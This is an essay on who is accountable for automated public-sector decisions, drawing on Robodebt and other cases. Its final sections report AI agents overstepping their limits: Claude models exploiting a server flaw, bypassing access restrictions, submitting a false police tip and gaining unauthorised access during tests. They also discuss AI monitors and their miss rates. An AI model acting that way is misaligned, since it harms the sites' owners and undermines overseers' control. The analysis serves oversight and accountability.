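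1. The agency has named a person to oversee the tool.
2. A person who oversees the tool can find out about its wrong decisions and prevent them.
3. Anyone who can do that is responsible for those decisions.
4. The named person is therefore responsible for the tool's decisions.

The agency can make the first premise true by issuing a letter of appointment. The letter gives the person a duty, and also makes them accountable if a forum can question them.

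The second premise is usually false. Even in a month when officers clear 60% of the wrong flags, 280 remain, or 56 per officer. An officer could have caught some of these because a payslip in the file contradicted the flag, but not those where the claimant never sent the payslip. The accountable official, by contrast, can lower the number of wrong flags by changing the threshold but can't prevent any particular one.

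The third premise is true only in some senses of "responsible". Somebody who could have prevented an error may still have a good excuse, such as having only four minutes per claim. Liability depends on the law, which may make the agency pay for errors that nobody could have prevented.

The argument therefore supports a claim about duty and, where there is a working forum, about accountability. To show that someone deserves blame for a wrong decision, the agency would also need to know what that person could see and do at the time.

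### The responsibility gap

Sometimes there may be nobody to blame. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that people hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because the maker or operator can predict and control what it does. A machine that keeps learning changes its own behaviour, so neither can fully predict it. Matthias thought it would be unjust to blame them, and unrealistic to give up such machines.

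People can be responsible for an AI tool's errors without being able to predict each one. Nobody at the benefits agency can predict which correct claims the tool will flag tomorrow, but everyone can know that it will flag about 700 a month. Similarly, a council that leaves a dangerous road unlit can expect accidents without knowing who will crash. Whoever launches a tool with a known error rate is responsible for accepting that rate. The gap in responsibility is therefore limited to errors that no reasonable test would have revealed, and monitoring limits how long those errors can go unnoticed. If the tool drifts unexpectedly, nobody may be at fault for the first month's errors, but somebody probably is by the sixth month, because monitoring should have revealed the problem.

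Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci divide the problem further in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

| Gap | What is missing | At the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone whom it would be fair to blame | The tool fails in a way no test could have shown |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own part in what happened | An officer can't say why he upheld a flag |
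| Public accountability | Officials who can explain a decision to citizens | The accountable official can't say why group B gets more wrong flags |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duties and are able and willing to meet them | Everyone assumes that somebody else checks the unflagged claims |

They argue that these gaps can also arise with systems that don't learn, and that their causes are organisational and legal as well as technical. This makes their account more useful to public institutions than Matthias's, because an agency can do something about a confused division of labour.

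### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven had earlier proposed a remedy in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), which set two conditions for meaningful human control, a demand that came from the debate about autonomous weapons. Under the "tracking" condition, the system must respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it. Under the "tracing" condition, the outcome must be traceable to at least one person who understands both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

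Neither condition requires a person to approve each output. The benefits agency's automatic payment of 9,000 claims could meet both conditions if the tool responds to signs of false income and the official who set the threshold understands how much it misses. An officer who signs every refusal without reading it would not meet either condition.

Tracking is hard to apply because someone has to decide whose reasons count. A tool built to save money may respond very well to its designers' reasons and still treat people unjustly. Public institutions have a partial answer that weapons designers may lack, because statutes set out who is entitled to what. The two conditions also include no measure, so an agency can't use them to determine how much an official has to understand.

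### The moral crumple zone

When there is a responsibility gap, nobody can fairly be blamed, but an institution may blame somebody anyway. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how responsibility for a failure can fall on a person who had little control over the automated system. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

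One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room led the operators to think it had closed. Much of the blame still fell on them.

A case officer can easily be blamed for failures he had little control over, because the refusal carries his signature but not the names of the people who chose the threshold and the staffing level. The EDPS warns institutions not to use a human's presence to deflect accountability for the system's decisions.

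However, the person nearest the machine is sometimes careless, and Elish's idea should not excuse everyone who works with one. The benefits agency could use its test claims to help tell whether an officer was careless. If nine out of ten officers clear a certain wrong flag, the one who upheld it should explain why. If almost nobody clears it, the fault probably lies in the screen, the training or the workload.

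### Assigning responsibility in advance

One proposed way for institutions to close the responsibility gap is to appoint someone to be responsible. In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggest that a senior enough person could accept responsibility in advance for what an autonomous weapon does, even without a causal link to a particular act. Public life has similar customs, such as ministers resigning over mistakes they knew nothing about.

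Assigning responsibility to an official in advance works well for duty, accountability and liability, which institutions create by rules anyway, but it works badly for blame. Agreeing to pay for someone else's mistake doesn't make a person to blame for it. If the agency gives an official the title without the power to stop the tool, it has only chosen in advance who will be blamed for others' mistakes.

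Assigning someone the role is fair if they receive the information, staff and authority it requires, and can refuse the role if they don't. An official who accepts on those terms can also deserve blame later if she neglects a duty she was able to carry out. The benefits agency should therefore show a candidate the tool's error figures before she signs, and let her accept on conditions such as a monthly random check.

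### What Robodebt automated

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a simple calculation without machine learning, so it did not have the responsibility gap Matthias described. Establishing who was responsible still required a royal commission, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes. It heard 115 witnesses and received more than 958,000 documents from the government before reporting in July 2023.

According to the overview reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the Department of Human Services had long compared benefit records with tax data. It used to pick about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year for a compliance officer, who checked the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, required the employer to provide details. Robodebt was meant to cover 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, mostly without staff.

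The system asked people to explain online why their declared income differed from the tax figure. If they didn't reply or couldn't explain the difference, it spread the employer's figure evenly over the period the employer had given and calculated a debt from the average. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months and then spent six months on benefits. If the employer gave the whole year as the period, the system would assume an income of A$1,000 every fortnight, including the 13 in which the person earned nothing. The law based entitlement on what people actually earned each fortnight, so the resulting debt could be entirely false.

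Some people confirmed the annual figure because it was correct, and nobody warned them that the system would then average it. The department could also add a 10% penalty.

Staff could do little about this. The savings depended on keeping them out of the process, so the department left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters and told officers to send people back to the website. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Commission's finding that the automation ran on business rules "with no ability to move outside of specific and defined action".

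In early 2017, after heavy public criticism, the minister responsible put a person back into the process by adding a manual step before the system calculated a debt by averaging. An officer might now notice that the software had counted an employer twice, but even a careful check could not fix the main fault, which was that averaging was not a lawful way to prove a debt.

Some staff saw the problem. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned her supervisor, a help desk and two directors in 2016 that the process didn't gather enough information to calculate debts properly. In January 2017 she wrote to the head of the department. The Canberra Times reported that she was among several public servants who told the Commission that nobody had taken their concerns seriously.

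### Who was at fault

Taylor had knowledge but no control. The Commission looked for fault mainly among people who had control, and asked what they knew. The table draws on an official summary of the Commission's report, released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

| Person | Role in 2015 | The Commission's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Kathryn Campbell | Head of the Department of Human Services | Knew that the proposal to Cabinet was misleading and stayed silent |
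| Serena Wilson | Senior official at the Department of Social Services | Did not know that averaging would go ahead, but refrained from asking too closely |
| Scott Morrison | Minister for Social Services | Allowed Cabinet to be misled by failing to make an obvious inquiry |
| Marise Payne | Minister for Human Services | Could reasonably rely on the assurance in the proposal |

The proposal stated that the law did not need to change, although an earlier document had told both ministers that it did. The Commission held that Morrison should have questioned this contradiction before he put the proposal to Cabinet's expenditure committee. It found that Payne had no reason to expect her officials to use averaging, because averaging went against the proposal's wording. The Commission treated Payne's blame and her accountability as separate questions. It did not fault her for relying on the proposal,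 but it noted that her department had misled Cabinet and left her responsibility as a minister for parliament and the voters to judge.

Morrison contests the criticism. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* reports that when the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) cleared him of corrupt conduct in March 2026, he argued that ministers must be able to rely on their departments' advice. The NACC's finding is compatible with the criticism, since a person can fail to ask an obvious question without being corrupt.

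The NACC examined six people whom the royal commission had referred to it. The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* records serious corrupt conduct by two of them. In 2015, Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, intentionally misled officials at Social Services. In 2017, Wilson intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal bodies. The NACC referred neither for prosecution because it had too little admissible evidence.

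SBS reported that a separate taskforce found that Campbell, her successor Renée Leon and ten unnamed public servants had breached the public service's code of conduct. APSC's *Taskforce establishment and inquiry outcomes* explains that the royal commission had sent the Public Service Commissioner only the names of current employees, because only they could face a sanction. Former officials could therefore be found at fault but not penalised.

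The state bore the liability. Santow and Sacher (2026), of the University of Technology Sydney, write that half a million people were affected and that addressing the injustice cost taxpayers about A$2 billion.

These findings don't fit Elish's pattern neatly, since the inquiries blamed senior people, not case officers. But the scheme had already made the people with the least control bear the consequences. Benefit recipients were expected to produce payslips up to five years old, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. The Commission was aware of several suicides among people who had received debts. Officials may have reviewed individual cases, but neither department responded to the deaths by examining the scheme as a whole.

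Robodebt also shows how accountability can fail even when a forum exists. The Ombudsman investigated the scheme in 2017, and the Commission found that two departments had acted to deceive the investigators. A forum can't properly judge an actor's explanation if the actor controls all the evidence. This is a strong reason to let outside auditors read an automated system's logs directly.

### What has changed since

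The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that Australia consider a single legal framework for automation in government. Under this framework, people would have a clear way to get a decision reviewed, and outside experts could examine the rules and algorithms. The commission also proposed a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

The government has done more about officials' honesty than about automation. According to the NACC, it has carried out the recommendations on the budget process and on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman. iTnews' *Gov agencies must allow investigator access to IT systems under robodebt bill* describes one of the government's bills, which required public servants to assist the Ombudsman's investigators and made it an offence to withhold reasonable help.

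The general framework for automated decisions still did not exist in September 2026, more than three years after the report. Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) would require that humans oversee high-risk decisions and have the power to override them, and would provide a right to review. Chaney, an independent, says that an algorithm decided older people's care funding for most of a year and staff could not override it. She says the later fix covers only "clearly incorrect" results. According to Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026), the government is unlikely to support her bill because the Attorney-General's Department is still consulting on its own version.

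Meanwhile, automation in welfare continues. Santow and Sacher warned in June that a bill on disability support would permit automated decisions with few safeguards. In October, Brookes (2026) reported in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* that the government was about to resume some automated penalties for welfare recipients. It had begun suspending them more than two years earlier because of an error-ridden IT system and failures to apply the law. The employment department promised IT changes and better guidance and training. Judging by Robodebt, training is probably the least important of these, because the officers in that scheme mostly lacked power rather than skill.

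### A letter that nobody decided to send

An earlier Australian case, *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), raises the possibility that an automated output is not legally a decision. A taxpayer received a letter in which the tax office agreed to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, including estimated interest. He paid it, but the office then said that he still owed interest because it had never decided to waive it.

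An official had entered some details into a computer template, which generated the letter, and had not checked the letter before it was sent. Two of the three Federal Court judges held that a decision normally requires both a mental process in which a person reaches a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The letter appeared to express a conclusion, but nobody had reached one, so the tax office had not decided to cancel the interest.

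The third judge, Duncan Kerr, disagreed. He thought the legal idea of a decision had to keep up with how agencies now make decisions. His view seems fairer to the public, because a person who receives an official letter can't know whether anyone thought about it, and the majority's rule let an institution benefit from its own failure to check.

The same rule could also help someone who receives a false debt notice from a machine. If nobody has decided that the debt exists, she can argue that there is no valid debt, but she may then have trouble using an appeal procedure that covers only decisions.

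Legislation can avoid this problem. Australia's social security law treats a decision made by an approved computer program as a decision of the department's secretary. The secretary is therefore legally answerable for the decision, even without knowing anything about the claimant. But whether the secretary deserves blame still depends on control and knowledge.

### Officer, official, institution or supplier

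Bovens discusses the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an organisation's decisions that outsiders struggle to find the one who is responsible. With AI, those people include the supplier's staff. There are four main ways to assign responsibility.

| Who | What they control | What they can fairly answer for | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case officer | The outcome of one claim | Careless work on that claim | Takes the blame for the tool |
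| Senior official | The threshold, staffing, monitoring and suspension | The pattern of errors | Holds the title without the power |
| Institution | Its budget, procedures and contracts | Repayment and compensation | Nobody inside it feels the cost |
| Supplier | The design and updates | Defects and false information about accuracy | Hides behind trade secrets |

Holding case officers responsible for a decision may make them read the file more carefully, but it can also make them defensive. If managers punish officers for clearing a flag on a faulty claim but not for upholding one on a correct claim, officers will learn to uphold flags.

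Canada gives the main duties to more senior officials. The 2023 version of its directive on automated decisions assigned them to the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, or to another person named by the head of the department. The June 2025 update further strengthened senior-level accountability, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. Senior officials are well placed to deal with errors that only appear across many claims, because they can order a random check or stop the tool. But they may have changed jobs by the time the harm comes to light. The Robodebt commission therefore recommended making clear that Australia's Public Service Commissioner can investigate former agency heads.

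It is best to hold the institution as a whole liable, because a claimant can't be expected to find out whether an officer, a threshold or a software update cost her a month's rent. Sill (2026), in *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes*, a commentary for the Reason Foundation, an American think tank, calls for enforceable accountability for both agencies' own AI and their vendors' AI. The weakness of institutional liability is that the institution pays with public money. The A$2 billion spent on Robodebt did not come from the people who designed it, so compensation can't replace questioning named officials.

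The supplier knows most about how the tool works, but a claimant has no contract with the supplier. The benefits agency should pay her first and then recover the money if the supplier caused the fault, for instance with an update that made the tool worse for group B. If the agency chose the threshold or ignored a stated limit of the tool, it should bear the cost. The agency needs version records and test results to tell who caused the fault. If it signed a contract without access to them, it can't blame the supplier when it is unable to explain what went wrong.

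## When no one can review every case: high volumes and AI agents

Suppose the benefits agency extends its tool to propose a decision on all 10,000 claims a month. The tool proposes refusing the 1,000 claims it flags and paying the other 9,000. If the same five officers had to approve every proposal, they would have 4.2 minutes for each.

The tool would wrongly propose refusing 700 claims and paying 200. It would look better than it is because the other 91% of its proposals would be right, and an officer who approved every proposal unread would usually be right too. But 70% of the proposed refusals would be wrong, and wrong refusals do the most damage.

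Gaube and colleagues accept that oversight is sometimes not humanly possible. They warn that badly designed oversight can create an "illusion of human control", in which people have the responsibility to prevent harm but not the means. Asking five officers to approve 10,000 claims would come close to this, so the agency has to choose which cases the officers review.

### What each option leaves unsupervised

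The table shows six ways to use the officers' 700 hours a month.

| Option | What the officers do | What nobody supervises |
|---|---|---|
| Review high-stakes cases | Check the 1,000 proposed refusals | 9,000 payments, 200 of them wrong |
| Review uncertain cases | Check the 1,000 proposals the tool is least sure of | Mistakes the tool makes with confidence |
| Review a random sample | Check 1,000 proposals of any kind | The other 9,000 proposals |
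| Set limits in advance | Decide what the tool may do, and test it | Errors within the limits |
| Review on appeal | Reopen the decisions that people contest | Wrong decisions that nobody contests |
| Do not automate | Decide 1,000 claims by hand | The officers' own mistakes, while 9,000 claims wait |

The agency already reviews the proposed refusals, which makes sense if a wrong refusal is much worse than a wrong payment. Managers may prefer to review uncertain cases, because the tool does the sorting. However, the tool that makes the mistakes also estimates how certain each case is. If it wrongly proposed a refusal with high certainty, the claimant would be refused without anyone looking at her file.

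The agency can measure how well the tool works by checking random samples, but this protects few claimants. On average, 1,000 random checks would include 70 of the 700 wrong refusals, and the agency would send out the other 630.

Limits take effect as fast as the tool works. The agency could let the tool pay claims but never refuse them, or make it stop after 60 proposed refusals in a day. The UK Government accepts this kind of control where live review is impossible. But limits only guard against dangers that somebody foresaw. Robodebt, for example, strictly followed rules that were themselves faulty.

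Relying on appeals instead of reviewing refusals beforehand saves the agency time only to the extent that people don't appeal, and some people who don't appeal have good cases. If all 1,000 people whom the tool refused appealed, the officers would have 42 minutes for each appeal, the same as for reviewing each refusal beforehand. Appeals are still worth having alongside other checks, because claimants can supply facts that were never in the file.

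Without automation, the five officers could decide 1,000 claims a month at 42 minutes each, and the queue would grow by 9,000 each month. For most benefits, that backlog would be worse than the tool's errors. Working without automation is more realistic for rare and severe decisions, such as taking a child into care, where an institution has few cases and can't undo a mistake.

People can control a system's overall results without reading every file. For example, an official who forbids the tool to refuse anyone prevents more wrong refusals than any case officer could. But a low overall error rate does not help a claimant whose case the tool gets wrong, so the agency should keep individual review for refusals, where it matters most, and use limits and sample checks for payments.

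### AI agents in government

These options assume that the system produces one output per claim. An AI agent might instead look up records, write to an employer, wait for an answer and then change a payment, all by itself.

*Governing with agentic AI* (2026), by an OECD working group of government officials, describes a shift from tools that answer questions and support decisions to systems that act with more autonomy. Nearly all OECD governments have adopted AI in some form. The officials say they are already grappling with agents in their own systems, and that the technology is developing faster than the arrangements for governing it. They expect countries to use agents differently because their laws, administrative traditions and technical capacity differ. These views are the officials' own and not necessarily the OECD's.

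According to the working group, a person sets an agent's goal and boundaries but does not direct each step. This keeps officials in charge only if the boundaries are precise and somebody checks that the agent stays within them. For example, the instruction "Resolve this claim" sets a goal but doesn't specify whether the agent may contact the claimant's landlord.

Public bodies also had to deal with agents they had not chosen to use. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which Claude models acted in ways nobody intended on real websites, including some run by US federal, state and local agencies. Claude submitted sensitive forms, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token. In a Ukrainian-language article, *Anthropic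 Cannot Reliably Control Its AI Agents*, Sizov (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents broke into websites, including some run by the Australian government, in search of information. The benefits agency should therefore expect some of the claims and tips it receives to come from agents, whether or not it uses one itself.

### Approving every step or only the result

One way to keep control of an agent is to make it ask before each step. If the agency's agent takes 20 steps per claim, 10,000 claims a month would produce 200,000 requests, and the officers would have 12.6 seconds for each.

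The requests would also be monotonous. If 99% of the steps were right, an officer would see 99 harmless requests for every bad one. Yet errors accumulate over the 20 steps of a claim. If they occurred independently, all 20 steps would be right in about 82% of claims (0.99²⁰), so roughly 1,800 claims a month would contain at least one wrong step.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, normally asks users before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests and that, over time, they stop paying close attention to what they approve. The acceptance rate alone doesn't prove inattention, since most requests may deserve approval.

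An officer who approves only the result saves time but can't see how the agent reached it. Suppose an agent asks a claimant for payslips, gets no reply in two weeks and proposes a refusal. The officer reads that the claimant did not respond, but can't see that the agent wrote to an old address when the tax records had a newer one. Approving each step might not have helped either, because "send a letter to the address on file" sounds harmless. The officer would need to see which record each step relied on before the letter went out.

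It is better to require approval before a step that affects someone or is hard to undo. Claude Code's "auto mode", which replaces most requests to the user with automated checks, follows a similar principle. The agent may read files freely and edit those in its own project, where the user can reverse the changes. An automated check reviews riskier actions, such as running commands or using outside services.

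The benefits agency could let the agent read records and write drafts by itself but require it to ask an officer before sending a letter or changing a payment. Even one request per claim would again leave officers 4.2 minutes for each claim. The agency would have to require approval for fewer steps, for example only those that stop or reduce a payment.

### From approving to interrupting

People who use agents often stop approving individual actions and watch the agent work instead. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions. The figures for experienced users are in the jc-aiwiki notes on the study.

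| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions that run without approvals | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Rate of interruptions | 5% | About 9% |

The increase in interruptions suggests that experienced users are still paying attention, but they seem to have moved from approving each action to stepping in when something looks wrong. The Decoder, a technology news site, is more sceptical and says they don't intervene much more often. Part of the change may come from the default settings, which require approval until a user turns that requirement off. These figures don't measure whether people interrupted at the right moments.

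The pattern may not carry over to a public office. A programmer usually watches an agent work on a project they know well, and can undo much of what it does. The agent typically worked for about 45 seconds between a user's messages, although the longest stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months. An officer at the benefits agency would have to follow about 2,000 claims a month, most of which she had never read, and could not take back a letter once it was sent.

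### How long a mistake goes unnoticed

If nobody approves each step, it matters a lot how quickly someone notices a mistake. An institution can measure this as time to detection, the time between a system's mistake and when someone responsible for the system learns of it.

On 18 July 2026, a model called Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. In the form, the model indicated that it might have information about one of the cases. Anthropic had given it the task of inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police didn't know about this until Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*.

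That was 81 days after the tip. The 81 days include the time Anthropic took to report the mistake after finding it, so detection was faster. According to Sizov, Anthropic found the problems it disclosed in October during a review of its models' activity that began in July.

The police had the tip in their records all along, but it was marked as spam and nobody had forwarded it. This prevented harm, but it also meant investigators had no reason to ask where the tip came from. Anthropic describes the real-world impact of the cases it found as minimal. A more convincing tip might have reached a detective or a victim's family.

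The same delay would matter more at the benefits agency because it handles about 330 claims a day. An AI agent with a fault that spoiled 1% of those claims would affect about three people if somebody stopped it within a day, and about 270 if it ran for 81 days.

Time to detection is a limited measure because it counts only the mistakes that somebody eventually finds. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives an example from a separate set of incidents. In July, the company scanned roughly 141,000 records of its models' work and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. The scan had overlooked some of the relevant records, and the company found a fourth case, from January, only in August. An average detection time calculated in July would have left out that case, which went unnoticed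 for about seven months.

The benefits agency could get a fairer figure by planting harmless faults, such as a wrong address, in its test claims and timing how long its staff take to notice them. It should count any fault they never find as a failure rather than leave it out of the average.

### AI that monitors AI

After finding the January case, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million records. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. If the benefits agency's five officers had split the 9.2 million records and spent one minute on each, they would have needed about 18 years.

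AI monitors can also act before any harm occurs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August 2026, describes a monitor that watches for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. That monitor would probably not have stopped the false tip in Philadelphia, because using web pages was the model's task and monitors, like limits, mainly catch what their designers thought to look for.

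The most useful figures on reliability come from the automated check in Claude Code's auto mode. A fast filter looks at each risky action, and a slower check re-examines whatever the filter stops. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

| | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
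| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Unwanted actions let through | 6.6% | 17% |

With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for both stages could be between about 9% and 30%. The check also ran on Sonnet 4.6, which is an older model as of late 2026, so a current one might do better. Anthropic says that auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and recommends the mode mainly to people who would otherwise have no checks.

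In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected that an action was dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A request to "clean up" some work, for example, does not give permission to overwrite its history. This matters for public institutions because an official's authority also has limits. An instruction to recover an overpayment does not authorise an agent to stop all of a claimant's benefits.

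Anthropic excluded the agent's own explanations from the check's input so that they could not sway it towards a bad decision. The check performed worse in tests that included the agent's messages and the results of its actions. An officer who reads an agent's well-written summary before the evidence may be swayed in the same way.

By October 2026, Anthropic, which developed the monitors, was also relying on a limit set in advance. Sizov reports that the company turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it was confident that it could monitor and control its agents. The company also said that its training was not yet sufficient for skills such as web search and computer use. A benefits agency has even more reason to set limits in advance, because it has less expertise and less access to the model.

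### Does a person who sees only alerts still supervise?

The rates from auto mode give a rough idea of what a monitor could do for the benefits agency. Suppose that 1% of the agent's 200,000 monthly steps are wrong, that the monitor performs as it did in Anthropic's tests, and that every step it blocks goes to an officer. Mistakes on benefit claims differ from programming mistakes, so this is only an illustration.

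| Per month | Officers approve every step | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps that reach an officer | 200,000 | 18,700 | 2,450 |
| Time for each | 12.6 seconds | 2.2 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Wrong steps that nobody sees | 0 | 132 | 340 |

The zero in the last row is misleading, because an officer with 12.6 seconds would see every wrong step but probably approve most of them. With both stages, the officers would have time to think about 1,660 wrong steps. This is the best argument that a person who sees only alerts can still supervise, just as a fire service can control fires without watching every building.

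However, people eventually notice a burning building even if the alarm fails, whereas a wrongly refused claimant may just go without the money. The officers would not know about the 340 wrong steps that raised no alert. The monitor could fail most often in the same cases as the agent, especially if both use the same model. Officers who only answer alerts might also lose the experience they need to judge them.

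Such an officer supervises only the steps that reach her, and only if she can stop or change them. The agency shouldn't tell claimants that she supervises the rest. Somebody can still supervise the agent as a whole if they have the authority to suspend it and a way to learn what the monitor misses. Random checks would reveal this slowly, because only about two in every 1,000 steps that raised no alert would be wrong. Planting known faults would show the miss rate much sooner, but only for the kinds of fault planted. If the agency can't spare the staff for either method, it should let the agent prepare decisions but not carry them out.
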